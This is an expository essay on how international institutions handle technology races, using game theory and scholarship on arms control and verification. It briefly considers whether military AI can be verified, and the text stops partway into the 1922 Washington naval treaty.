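# International institutions and technology races: when they work and why

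## Races, free-riding and what an institution can change

States set up international institutions to govern their behaviour towards one another. *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, a 2001 paper by the political scientists Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, defines them as "explicit arrangements, negotiated among international actors, that prescribe, proscribe, and/or authorize behavior". This definition covers treaties, organisations with a staff and a headquarters, such as the World Health Organization, and diplomatic immunity, which has rules but no bureaucracy or enforcement body. It excludes tacit understandings, even those that work well.

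Governments have used international institutions to limit battleships, stop the spread of nuclear weapons and phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. They are now trying to build some for advanced artificial intelligence. The record is mixed, in large part because of the incentives states face. Governments can sincerely want the same outcome while each prefers not to do its part. Political scientists call this a collective-action problem, in which each party acts in its own interest and all end up worse off than they could be.

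### Free-riding and two kinds of race

The simplest collective-action problem is free-riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint or effort without contributing. A country that keeps burning coal while its neighbours pay to stop gets the same climate as they do and saves the expense. It need not be competing with anyone. Its neighbours' efforts still do some good, though less than if it joined in.

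In a race to the bottom, states lower standards or taxes one after another to attract or keep business. For example, one country cuts its corporate tax rate, firms move there, and the country they left cuts its own rate to win them back. Both may end up with roughly the same firms as before but less tax revenue. The first country to cut takes business from those that haven't, so each cut adds to the pressure on the rest to follow.

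Fear of falling behind drives a technology race. After Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, Germany began building ships of the same type, and each country took the other's programme as a reason to build more. Rivals in this position hurry, and cutting back on tests and precautions is an obvious way to save time.

These situations differ in what a single outsider can do to an agreement. A large coal-burning country outside a climate treaty makes the treaty less effective. A low-tax country outside a tax agreement can drain business from the members. A rival outside an arms agreement may threaten the members' survival, which may lead them to abandon the agreement even if all of them have complied with it.

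### Three games and what each one lacks

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can show concisely what is missing in each case. Suppose two states each choose between X and Y. In the first two games below, X means restraining a technology and Y means going ahead with it. In the coordination game, X and Y are two technical standards. The numbers are the first state's payoffs, or how much it values each outcome. The second state's payoffs mirror them.

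| First state's choice, second state's choice | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Coordination game |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, X | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| X, Y | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y, X | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Y, Y | 1 | 1 | 3 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, two states each choose between going ahead and restraint. If the other state restrains itself, going ahead yields 5 and restraint yields 3. If the other goes ahead, going ahead yields 1 and restraint yields 0. Going ahead is better either way, so both states do it and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each. A promise does not help, because it doesn't change the payoffs. The states lack enforcement, meaning a penalty for defection (breaking the joint arrangement) that is larger than the gain from it. A fine of 3 on any state that goes ahead would reduce the 5 to 2 and the 1 to −2, making restraint better whatever the other state does.

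Nobody can levy such a fine on a great power. A more realistic penalty is retaliation by the state that kept its word. This lowers only the 5, the payoff for going ahead alone, because when both states go ahead, neither has been wronged. If retaliation cuts the 5 to 2 and the payoff when both go ahead stays at 1, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game.

In an assurance game, each side wants to cooperate if it is confident that the other will. Suppose a state gets 3 if both hold back, 2 if it alone goes ahead, 1 if both go ahead and 0 if it alone holds back. Two outcomes are then stable, one in which both hold back and one in which neither does. If a state assigns probability *p* to the other's restraint, holding back yields 3*p* on average and going ahead yields 1 + *p*, so restraint is the better choice when *p* is above one half. If the lone defector gets 2.9 instead of 2, the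 threshold rises to about 91 per cent, and a slight suspicion is enough to restart the race even though both governments would rather stop. If the lone defector still gets 2 but early warning raises the payoff for holding back alone from 0 to 0.5, the threshold falls to one third. An institution can therefore reassure states by giving them better grounds for confidence or by reducing the harm they suffer when that confidence is misplaced.

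In a coordination game, both states want to match, and once they have settled on a standard neither gains by leaving it. They need a focal rule, one that each expects the other to follow, but not punishment or reassurance. Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, gives the example of commuters who meet under the clock at Grand Central Station. Agreement is harder when the states favour different standards. Suppose standard X gives the first state a payoff of 5 and the second 3, and standard Y does the reverse. Either standard will hold once chosen, but the states may argue for years about which to choose.

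Different problems thus call for institutions of different strength. *The Limits of "Rational Design"* (Duffield, 2003) summarises earlier work by the political scientist Lisa Martin, which holds that strong incentives to defect should lead to relatively strong organisations. In her account, coordination problems do not require such organisations, and in assurance problems the organisation's role is limited to exchanging information.

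But governments cannot observe the payoffs directly. An arms build-up looks much the same from outside whether the state behind it wants superiority (and would take the 5) or only fears inferiority. Koremenos and colleagues ask whether India's nuclear tests reflected a wish to gain at Pakistan's expense or to defend India against China. Governments also have reasons to misstate their motives. Inspections and data exchanges may be enough if the rival is merely afraid, but if it is greedy, the other side will only learn sooner that it has been cheated.

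### Whose effort counts

Safety from a dangerous technology is often a public good, meaning that nobody can withhold it from others and one country's benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's. Public goods differ in how individual contributions combine. Suppose three states contribute 4, 4 and 0.

For some goods the total contribution matters, and the world gets 8. Limiting climate change is one example, since a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted. For other goods the weakest contributor sets the level, and the world gets 0. Smallpox remained a threat to every country until 1977, when health workers stopped the virus in Somalia, the last place where it circulated naturally. For a third kind of good a single provider is enough, and the world gets 4. One state with a suitable rocket could deflect an asteroid for everyone.

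Which states an institution has to win over depends on how their contributions combine. If the idle state raises its contribution from 0 to 1, the total-effort good improves by 1, as it would if any other state had done so. The weakest-contributor good goes from nothing to something, which no extra effort by the other two could have achieved. The single-provider good does not change. Total-effort goods tend to produce a prisoner's dilemma, because each state bears the full burden of its contribution and gets back only a fraction of the benefit. Where the weakest contributor decides the outcome, states that are all able to make the effort face something closer to an assurance game, in which matching the others is worthwhile but doing more than the least active member is a waste. Such an agreement may then need money or training for the state that cannot keep up. With single-provider goods,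 states still have to settle who will provide the good, but this may not matter much if one state wants it badly enough to supply it alone.

Dangerous technologies frequently have the weakest-contributor structure. A pathogen that escapes from one careless laboratory can undo the care taken in all the others.

### Why states without a government build institutions

None of this explains why a written agreement should matter among states that recognise no authority above them. Keohane wrote *After Hegemony* to answer that question for trade and money, as the American dominance that had underpinned the post-war economic order was waning. His term, "regimes", is broader than "institutions" as used above because it includes unwritten principles and norms.

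Keohane distinguishes cooperation from harmony. Under harmony, the policies each state pursues out of self-interest already suit the others, so there is nothing to negotiate. Governments cooperate when they adjust their policies to one another because those policies would otherwise conflict, and this may involve threats as well as promises.

He then borrows an argument from the economist Ronald Coase. Soot from a paint factory dirties the washing at a laundry next door. The laundry could enclose its yard for $20,000, or the factory could stop the soot for $10,000. Coase pointed out that, without a court or regulator stepping in, the laundry could pay the factory a sum between the two figures to stop the soot, and both would gain. But his result requires a legal framework that settles who is liable for what, full information on both sides, and bargaining that costs nothing. World politics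 meets none of these conditions. Keohane therefore inverts the theorem. He argues that because the conditions are missing, states leave mutually beneficial bargains unmade, and they value institutions that partly supply those conditions.

Keohane ranks information as the most important thing institutions supply. A government considering an agreement is like someone buying a used car. The seller knows whether the car is bad but the buyer doesn't, so a sensible buyer may turn down a good one. An institution can help by setting standards of conduct, observing who meets them and giving all members the same facts. Secrecy can therefore be a disadvantage in negotiation, contrary to common belief. Governments with closed decision-making find it hard to convince others that they mean what they promise, so their partners value any deal with them less.

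Institutions also make bargaining easier. Members have a place to meet, a staff, and rules they need not renegotiate each time. When one institution covers several issues, a state that loses on one can be compensated on another, which would be hard to arrange if separate ministries handled each issue. But institutions also make some bargains harder. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the post-war trade treaty, a discriminatory deal between two countries was a violation that justified retaliation and could affect their dealings on many other matters.

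A state that breaks a known rule gives others a reason to doubt its word elsewhere, so a government may protect its reputation by keeping a rule that goes against its interest on the issue at hand. The United States accepted limits on its freedom of action for some years under the Bretton Woods monetary arrangements, then broke them unilaterally in August 1971. Keohane uses the case to argue that governments often comply even when cheating would serve their narrow interests, but that no institution can compel them to keep complying.

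He adds that institutions are easier to maintain than to create. Creating one may take a dominant state, as the International Monetary Fund (IMF) did after the Second World War, or a sudden crisis like the one that led to the International Energy Agency. Once an institution is running, it produces information and working contacts that make it worth keeping, even after the dominant state has declined.

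Keohane's theory assumes that states share interests but fail to act on them because they lack information or because bargaining takes too much effort. That describes assurance and coordination problems well, but the theory is more limited when a race is a hard prisoner's dilemma. Better information then helps states identify who defected, but it doesn't remove the higher payoff from defecting, and someone must still be willing to accept the losses involved in punishing the defector.

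### Matching the design to the problem

Keohane's account explains why states want institutions at all, but says less about why some have four members and others nearly two hundred, or why some send inspectors and others only hold meetings. Koremenos and colleagues took up that question. Their premise is that states design institutions deliberately to advance their own goals, so that differences in design reflect differences in the problem. They single out five features:

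- membership: who may belong, from a club of rich countries such as the G7 to the whole United Nations;
- scope: which issues the institution covers, as when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered civilian nuclear technology to states that gave up the bomb;
- centralisation: whether one body performs tasks such as collecting information or judging disputes;
- control: how members make decisions, including weighted votes and vetoes;
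- flexibility: how far members can depart from the rules or renegotiate them when circumstances change.

Four kinds of problem are supposed to explain the choices. A distribution problem arises when several agreements are possible and the parties prefer different ones. An enforcement problem arises when the parties are tempted to cheat on whichever agreement they choose. The third problem is the number of actors and the inequalities among them. The fourth is uncertainty about what others are doing, what others want, or how the world works (how much oil lies under a disputed seabed, for instance).

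The paper uses these to derive sixteen "conjectures", so called because they were not deduced formally from a single model. One is that states will restrict membership more when the temptation to cheat is stronger, because a small club can reserve its benefits for members who contribute. Another is that states will centralise more, above all in gathering information, when it is harder to see what others are doing. A third is that states will build in more flexibility when they know less about an agreement's future effects. A fourth is that members' control will be more unequal when their contributions are more unequal, as when the founders of the United Nations gave a veto to the powers whose military and financial support they thought essential.

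The recommendations can conflict when an issue involves both enforcement and distribution problems. A small membership is better for enforcement, but a larger group has more ways to balance gains and losses. Such an issue needs a more complicated design, perhaps a small club that bargains over a wide range of subjects.

Eight studies in the same journal issue tested the conjectures on subjects ranging from river pollution to prisoners of war. The closing article, *Rational Design* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001), counted nearly 70 per cent of the findings as strongly positive and about 11 per cent as strongly negative. Conjectures involving uncertainty did best, with confirmation in thirteen of fourteen tests, while those involving enforcement failed in four of eight tests.

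The conjecture about small clubs was the most instructive failure. The evidence went against it in all three studies that addressed it. States rarely expel anyone from an institution, so exclusion is not much of a threat. In some cases exclusion would also be pointless. The Netherlands suffered from pollution that came down the Rhine, and an agreement without the upstream polluters would not have made the river cleaner. The Dutch ended up paying France, the stronger state, to pollute less. In a technology race, too, the state that others most want to punish by exclusion is often the one whose restraint they need.

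There are reasons to doubt how much the 70 per cent figure shows. Duffield points out that nine of the sixteen conjectures came up in two studies or fewer, and that two of the eight articles were mainly mathematical and contained little evidence. Several studies recorded only that uncertainty or a temptation to cheat existed, without measuring how large it was. This is a serious weakness, because nearly every international issue involves some uncertainty and nearly every treaty has some flexible clause, so finding both together proves very little.

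Thompson (2010), in *Rational design in motion*, tried a more demanding test. He looked at what governments argued for during the climate negotiations to see whether they wanted flexible rules because of uncertainty. Uncertainty explained the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 well. The rules later became even more flexible, but this was because of bargaining power and states' concern for their own share of the burden. Both episodes would have counted as successes for the conjecture.

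### Ideas and power

Constructivists hold that shared ideas and identities shape what states want, and they object that the framework takes those wants as given. In the classic statement of the contrast behind this objection, March and Olsen distinguish a logic of consequences, in which people weigh expected results against their preferences, from a logic of appropriateness, in which they do what befits someone with their identity. If a government never considers using a certain weapon because civilised states do not use it, it is wrong to describe its behaviour as weighing expected results.

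The journal issue included a critique by Wendt (2001), a leading constructivist, titled *Driving with the Rearview Mirror*. He objected that the project tested its conjectures without comparing them with rival explanations or deeper causes. The title refers to his practical objection that explaining past institutions is not enough for people designing future ones, who also need to know which institutions are effective and which values they ought to serve.

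Koremenos and colleagues largely conceded the last point. They had set effectiveness aside, and they agreed that their theory does not explain where preferences come from. They conceded less on norms, arguing that states create international institutions consciously and fight over what goes into them. Wendt had suggested that states would prefer rigid rules in areas such as human rights, since there is no exemption for mass murder. But in a random sample of 149 international agreements, 24 per cent of those on human rights contained escape clauses, compared with 5.4 per cent of the economic ones. Duffield made a related complaint, that the definition excludes tacit and imposed arrangements and those that consist mainly of shared beliefs. Koremenos and Snidal (2003) replied more briefly to this in *Moving Forward, One Step at a Time*, saying that they had deliberately limited the project to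 explicit, observable arrangements.

Realists, who see world politics as a contest for power and security, argue that institutions do little more than reflect what powerful states want and would want anyway. Koremenos and colleagues reply that governments would hardly spend years fighting over the design of something that made no difference. Institutions also outlast the balance of power that produced them. For example, Germany and Japan still have no permanent seat on the Security Council because they have not been able to reverse a decision made in 1944–45.

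That answer shows that institutions have some effect of their own, but not that power can be left out of the explanation. The authors argued that omitting power need not distort their results, since it has no obvious correlation with the problems they study. Duffield disagrees, and he seems right, because power affects how much a state loses when others cheat, and so how severe the enforcement problem is. In the games above, a strong state that trusts wrongly may get 0.5 where a weak one gets 0, so the strong state can accept an agreement that would be reckless for the weak one.

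Koremenos and colleagues acknowledge a further difficulty. Their evidence comes only from institutions that states created, and powerful states influence which institutions are created and what goals they pursue. The evidence therefore leaves out arrangements that a great power blocked at the outset.

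## When states can rely on each other's promises

Two states that play the prisoner's dilemma only once will both go ahead with the technology, whatever they promised beforehand. But rival governments usually deal with each other for decades, and a government that cheats this year may lose the other's restraint in every later year. If that loss would outweigh the gain from cheating, its rival can believe its promise even though no authority can enforce it.

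### What it takes to deter cheating

A repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how much states must value the future, and how likely they must be to catch cheating, for their promises to hold. In each round, a state receives R if both hold back, P if both go ahead, and T if it cheats while the other holds back. The weight δ (delta), between 0 and 1, is how much a state values the next round relative to this one. If δ is 0.9, a benefit of 10 in the next round is worth 9 now. Each state holds back until it catches the other cheating, then goes ahead in every later round, a strategy called grim trigger. The chance of catching a cheat in any one round is q.

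A state that keeps its promise receives R in every round, worth R/(1 − δ) in total. If it cheats once, it receives T immediately. After that it receives P for ever with probability q, or goes back to R for ever with probability 1 − q. Keeping the promise is at least as good as cheating when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δ[qP + (1 − q)R]/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting terms gives

δq(R − P) ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R).

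The left side represents the expected loss from punishment and the right side the immediate gain from cheating. A state that plans to cheat in every round until someone catches it faces the same condition. With R = 3 and P = 1, as in the earlier games, the condition requires the following chances of detection:

| Payoff from cheating (T) | Weight on the future (δ) | Detection needed per round (q) |
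|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 0.94 |
| 22 | 0.9 | impossible |

When cheating brings a modest advantage and governments are patient, even poor intelligence is enough to deter it. A government would do better to keep its promise even if cheating had an eight-in-nine chance of going unnoticed in any one round. If cheating brings a decisive lead, with a payoff (T) of 20, the other side has to catch it almost every time. Once T exceeds 21, even certain detection does not deter cheating, because the cheat gains more in a single round than it can lose afterwards.

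The formula understates the danger of decisive leads because it assumes that the victim can still retaliate. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gives the example of civil wars, where a faction that breaks a power-sharing deal may cripple its opponents for good. If a cheat's lead is so large that it still gets 3 per round after the other side finds out, it loses nothing by being punished, and inspections cannot deter it. The formula also leaves out what the victim loses. This omission makes no difference if each government is sure that the other follows the same strategy, but it matters a great deal to a government with doubts.

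The threat of permanent punishment is also hard to believe, because once both states are getting 1 per round, both would prefer to forget the violation and go back to 3. If they punish for only five rounds, the detection probability needed when T = 5 rises from 0.11 to 0.27. The model also leaves out false alarms. If an innocent act looked like cheating in 5 per cent of years, a grim trigger would end the agreement after twenty years on average, even if nobody cheated. Punishment is harder still among many states, because ending cooperation hurts those that complied. This problem is central to the economist Scott Barrett's models of environmental treaties.

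### A long future makes bargaining harder

This calculation treats R as fixed, as if the two states had already settled who would give up what. Fearon's main argument is that they rarely have. States can write an arms or trade treaty in many ways and they rank the options differently, so almost every attempt at cooperation involves bargaining over the terms before anyone can enforce them. He therefore thinks an issue is usually both a coordination problem and a prisoner's dilemma, and that it is a mistake to ask which one it is.

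His model has two states and two possible deals, each favouring a different state. Both states prefer either deal to none. Each holds out for the deal that favours it, and both forgo the benefits of an agreement until one gives in. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the terms they have chosen.

Fearon measures the quality of monitoring by Δ, the time that passes before the other side can detect a violation and respond. A state will keep to a deal under a grim trigger if

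rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c)/(a − z)],

where r is the rate at which it discounts the future (so a patient state has a low r), a is what it gains per year by cheating, c is what it loses per year if cooperation collapses, and z is its yearly benefit from the deal. Suppose a is 2, c is 1 and r is 10 per cent, and the deal divides a yearly benefit of 1 equally. The agreement holds if violations come to light within about seven years. If the deal gives one side only 0.1, that side will cheat unless the other can catch it within about four and a half years. Lopsided agreements thus need better monitoring, at least between states of equal strength.

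Patience makes agreements easier to enforce but harder to reach. If governments expect an agreement to last, they have more reason to hold out for better terms, because they will benefit from them for longer. Patient governments also mind less whether the benefits start this year or next. In one of Fearon's examples, the better deal is worth 20 per cent more than the worse one and leaders discount the future by 10 per cent a year. In the slowest equilibrium of the game, the average wait for an agreement is one year. At a discount rate of 2 per cent, the same formula gives five years.

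When governments expect to be unable to enforce any deal, they have no reason to bargain seriously, and may not bargain at all. Historians therefore mostly study talks in which enforcement looked manageable. They will tend to find arguments about terms and little fear of cheating, but this doesn't show that cheating is unimportant.

Fearon's evidence comes from trade and the early Cold War. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, negotiators made the key concessions in May 1967, just before the American government's authority to negotiate ran out. Fearon also quotes a 1955 memo in which the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power without getting enough in return. Dulles knew that the arms race was expensive, but he expected the Soviet Union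 to give in first.

Fearon calls this a preliminary assessment, and he has no good measure of how much different governments discount the future. The result also depends on having only two possible deals. If the states can propose compromises and know each other's bottom line, standard bargaining models predict immediate agreement. If they are unsure of each other's bottom line, long delays are possible again, because a state can hold out to show that it can withstand the delay. That case seems more realistic for rivals in a technology race, who have good reason to conceal how badly they need a pause.

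### Escape and exit clauses

States may bargain less hard if the terms are less final. An escape clause lets a country temporarily suspend some of its obligations without breaking or leaving the agreement. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001), one of the eight studies in the rational-design project, explains why nearly all trade agreements contain one. A government signing an agreement does not know how strongly its own industries will demand protection in five years. Under a grim trigger, giving in to them once would end cooperation altogether. With an escape clause, the government can raise a tariff temporarily, accept a penalty and then return to the agreement with its reputation intact.

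The penalty for using an escape clause must be high enough to deter governments from using it constantly, or the agreement will restrain nobody. But it must be low enough that a government under severe pressure will use the clause rather than abandon the agreement. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a country that used the main escape clause had to compensate the exporters it hurt or accept equivalent retaliation. Complaints about dumping (selling abroad at unfairly low prices) could bring similar protection without requiring compensation.

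Rosendorff and Milner add that escape clauses can ease Fearon's bargaining problem. If a state can get temporary relief from terms that turn out badly, it has less reason to hold out for perfect ones. But they derive their results for two identical countries, so their model cannot show how a strong and a weak state would divide the benefits.

This may not carry over well to weapons. A country can remove a tariff after a year and leave its partners roughly where they were, but it cannot unlearn what it learned from a year of unrestrained research. Arms treaties more often have exit clauses. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, allows a member to withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. A country gains less by leaving with notice than by cheating in secret because the other members have time to react, but the notice protects them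 only if it is long enough for them to do so.

### The objection from relative gains

The discussion so far has assumed that each state cares only about its own payoff. Many realists reject this assumption. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, Grieco (1988) argued that scholars who are hopeful about institutions misunderstand why the absence of a world government inhibits cooperation. In a passage that Lieshout quotes, Grieco says that a state will refuse or leave an arrangement that brings it large absolute gains if it believes its partners are gaining more. A partner could later become an enemy and use its advantage against the state.

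Cooperation is much harder to sustain when states care about relative gains. With the original payoffs and δ at 0.9, if each state subtracts half of the other's payoff from its own, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 0.11 to 0.39. If each subtracts more than about three quarters, even certain detection would not deter cheating. And if each cares only about the difference between their payoffs, mutual restraint is worth no more to them than an unrestrained race, because both leave the two sides level.

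John Mearsheimer, another realist, argued in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) that theories of cooperation deal with cheating but neglect relative gains. He also thought security differed from trade because a state that cheats on an arms agreement may gain enough to defeat its rival before the rival can recover.

Snidal, who later helped develop the rational-design framework, replied to the general argument in 1991. He accepted that relative gains impede cooperation between two states, but showed that the effect weakens considerably with more than two. If a deal gives one state 2 and its partner 3, while a third state gets nothing, the first state falls 1 behind its partner but moves 2 ahead of the outsider. If it refuses, the other two may make the deal without it, and it will fall behind both.

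Keohane and Lisa Martin argued in a 1995 reply to Mearsheimer that the importance of relative gains varies with circumstances. They also argued that states worried about unequal gains have more use for institutions, which can provide information about how the gains are being divided and help states find a fairer split.

Fearon's more precise response treats relative gains as a commitment problem, in which the state that gains more cannot credibly promise not to use its extra strength for threats later. To show that this problem blocked a deal, one needs evidence that leaders feared such threats, not just that they bargained hard for a larger share. Fearon finds little such evidence in Grieco's own cases, which concern trade between the United States and the European Community.

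These replies are convincing for trade among many countries but weaker for a race between two leading powers over a technology with military uses. In such a race, there may be no third state to fall behind, and the fear of later threats is reasonable.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Better monitoring raises q, which would seem to remedy most of these difficulties, including the temptation to cheat. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states so seldom do this, even though the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016. They attribute it to the transparency-security trade-off. A state can prove that it is not building a weapon by letting the other side inspect, but the inspectors may also learn things that would help in a war, such as where to aim or how poorly defended a base is.

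In the model, state A wants state B not to arm. The two divide a disputed prize worth 1 in every period, or 1/(1 − δ) in total. In each period B can try to arm at a cost k, and the attempt succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, A still detects it with probability τ. B can open up to inspection, which raises τ, or stay closed, leaving A to rely on its own spies and satellites. Either side can end the game in costly conflict, which may mean a war or an arms race. Arming improves B's prospects in that conflict, and inspections may improve A's.

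Without a deal, B stays closed and tries to arm, and A either tolerates this or responds with force or an arms build-up. In the paper's appendix, Coe and Vaynman point out that B stays closed because openness would weaken it in a conflict, not to hide its attempt to arm, which A expects anyway. So a state that turns inspectors away may be protecting other secrets, as later evidence suggests Iraq was before 2003.

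A deal between states A and B saves both the cost of arming and conflict. A can use some of that saving to reward B for holding back, but only if two requirements are met at once.

The transparency requirement is that B must not gain by arming in secret. In simplified notation,

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(N − L) − k.

S is the saving from the deal, N is what B could get from a conflict once newly armed, and L is what B gets if A catches and punishes it. The bracket on the left is the chance that A finds out, either because B succeeds and reveals its new weapon or because A detects a failed attempt. In words, the chance of discovery times the reward B would forfeit must be at least the expected benefit of arming minus its cost. The reasoning is the same as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

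The security requirement applies when B has opened up and A could profit from what its inspectors have learned:

1 + δI − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)C] ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

Here I is what A could get from a conflict after inspecting B, and C is what B can expect to get if it has shut out the inspectors but not yet managed to arm. A can break the deal by attacking or by using what it has learned to build up its own arms, and B can break it by expelling the inspectors and starting to arm openly. Each must get at least as much from keeping the deal as from breaking it, so the deal can hold only if their payoffs from breaking it add up to no more than the total there is to share.

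More intrusive inspections raise both τ and I, which makes the transparency requirement easier to meet and the security requirement harder. A deal is therefore possible only if the minimum openness that reassures A is no higher than the maximum that is safe for B. Suppose A needs a 60 per cent chance of detecting an attempt. If inspections become dangerous to B only when that chance exceeds 80 per cent, any level between 60 and 80 per cent is acceptable to both. If they become dangerous at 50 per cent, no inspection scheme can satisfy both sides.

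Coe and Vaynman conclude from this that if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, the two states could always make a deal, however great the temptation to cheat. In the simple repeated game, by contrast, no deal was possible once T exceeded 21. The results differ because a state that cheats in the simple game gets its whole gain before the other responds, whereas Coe and Vaynman assume short periods in which an attempt to arm has only a small chance of success. Perfect monitoring then reveals the attempt almost at once, and A is no worse off than it would have been without a deal. Their assumption fits building warships or enriching uranium fairly well, but it fits less well where a single discovery could change the balance overnight.

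How severe the trade-off between checking compliance and protecting secrets is depends on what is near the thing being inspected. Inspectors can check a ban on producing nuclear material by visiting a few large plants, but to check a ban on turning that material into bombs, they might have to search many military bases for small-scale work that is easy to disguise. States can sometimes avoid the problem with better satellites, or ease it with a neutral inspector who reports only whether the rules were kept. But both sides have to trust that the inspector will report violations and will not let spies in.

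Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in Iraq after 1991, in the arms talks between the world wars and in the Cold War. These rivalries account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, though that figure doesn't show how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Fearon offers a competing explanation for the Cold War, that American leaders in the 1950s wanted to hold out for better terms. Coe and Vaynman emphasize monitoring instead. In answer to a different argument, about belief in nuclear superiority, they note that even a government seeking superiority should want it as cheaply as possible. The two explanations are hard to separate, because when states cannot monitor a deal they have no reason to reveal what terms they would accept. Dulles's memo suggests, though, that better inspections alone would not have ended the arms race in 1955.

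### Which technologies can states check?

Most weapons share technology with civilian products, and this affects both sides of the trade-off. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that the label "dual use" is not very informative because nearly every technology fits it, so they ask two more specific questions.

Whether states can rely on each other's promises depends partly on how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses of a technology. A battleship doesn't look like a cargo ship, but many military drones look like commercial ones. That depends on the technology's physical features, how its makers develop it, where its users deploy it and how fast they could convert it from one use to the other. The harder it is to tell the uses apart, the more access inspectors need.

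The other question is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which Vaynman and Volpe call integration. The more widely a technology is used, the more an inspection reveals. Inspectors at a nuclear plant learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but inspectors at a drone factory may learn about many other weapons and commercial products.

To test this, they listed 24 technologies that states have armed themselves with in the modern era. Some changed character over time, so they counted 29 episodes in all.

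| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to tell apart** | 2 episodes: long-range rockets from 1970, space technology to 1970. Agreements on both. | 16 episodes, including warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles and artillery. Many agreements, with outside observation or restricted inspections. |
| **Military use hard to tell apart** | 6 episodes, including nuclear and chemical technology and early long-range rockets. Agreements on three, some with intrusive inspections. | 5 episodes: cyber weapons, drones from 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology from 1953, space technology from 1970. One agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, with serious verification problems. |

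Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right cell a "dead zone", and space technology had moved into it by the late 1970s. In the 1960s American intelligence could distinguish a scientific satellite from an orbiting weapon, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 needed no inspections. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also disable it, and armed forces and businesses relied on satellites for many tasks. The superpowers tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections would disclose too much.

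This is better evidence than the table, because the same two rivals succeeded before the technology changed and failed afterwards. Relations between them also worsened, but the talks had stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and the two governments had still signed an agreement on missiles that June. The table is weaker because Vaynman and Volpe rated the technologies themselves, already knowing the outcomes, and because only five episodes fall in the dead zone. They also set aside politics and the balance of power, so their typology describes obstacles but cannot by itself predict whether states will agree.

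Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone because military and civilian systems would look alike from outside, and access to their inner workings could reveal a great deal about other weapons and products. They conclude that controls on military AI face insurmountable challenges. They suggest that governments restrict the uses of such technologies that other states can observe, accepting that they would discover a violation only after the damage was done.

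That forecast goes beyond their data. They left out technologies that only form part of a weapon or improve its performance, and they describe AI as an enabling technology. Their own history also shows that a technology can become easier to control, as long-range rockets did once military missiles went into silos and no longer resembled space launchers. An agreement might also target something easier to observe than the AI system.

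### When a rival's politics change

Technology usually changes slowly, so it cannot easily explain why two rivals reject an arms control agreement one year and sign it a few years later. *Enemies in Agreement* (Vaynman 2026) argues that agreements become more likely when domestic political changes, such as a new leader, a cabinet reshuffle or public unrest, make a rival harder to predict. The book counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which makes them only somewhat more frequent than wars between states.

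Uncertainty can therefore encourage cooperation, contrary to the common view. A government that is 90 per cent sure its rival would cheat on any deal will not pursue one. If the rival then changes leaders and the estimate drops to 60 per cent, the government still expects cheating, but a deal with intrusive monitoring may now be worth trying. Vaynman calls this "risking". The other path, "hedging", starts from good relations. A government that puts the chance of cheating at 10 per cent may be content with an informal understanding. If upheaval abroad raises its estimate to 40 per cent, it will want a written agreement, though a light one with some exchange of information may be enough.

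Neither risking nor hedging requires trust, or even a correct guess about the new leader. Vaynman's main example of risking is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which American officials negotiated while still arguing about whether the new Soviet leadership meant to comply. Her example of hedging is the 1999 Lahore Declaration between India and Pakistan, which followed changes of leadership in both countries. She also tests the argument statistically on pairs of states, using measures of leadership change and unrest.

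Her argument is in tension with the repeated game, in which governments must expect to deal with each other for a long time. Political upheaval makes the future less certain and so weakens the threat of later punishment. By Fearon's reasoning, it should also make governments less stubborn about terms, because they expect any advantage to be shorter-lived. Upheaval may therefore make an agreement easier to reach but harder to keep. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, another of Vaynman's cases, followed the election of a new Iranian president. The United States abandoned it in 2018, after electing a new president.

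## Battleships and missiles: limits that rivals could check from outside

Governments could count a rival's battleships in the 1920s and its long-range missiles in the 1970s without sending anyone into its territory. Coe and Vaynman's model implies that states can limit weapons that can be counted this way without inspectors, and so avoid the transparency-security trade-off. The leading powers agreed on ceilings for both battleships and missiles, then kept competing in whatever the ceilings didn't cover.

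### The Washington treaty

In 1916 the US Congress authorised ten battleships and six battlecruisers, which were about as large as battleships but faster and less well armoured. Japan's parliament funded a plan for eight of each in 1920, and by the next year its navy was taking about a third of the national budget. Britain, heavily in debt after the war, ordered four battlecruisers in 1921 that would have been bigger than any warship afloat. None of the three countries could easily afford these ships, and Congress was already reluctant to pay for the ones it had authorised.

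The American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington in November 1921 by proposing that the three navies give up 66 capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), or nearly 1.9 million tons. Some were old, some half built and some only planned. The treaty that five powers signed in February 1922 kept most of this proposal and set a ceiling on each navy's total tonnage:

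| | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
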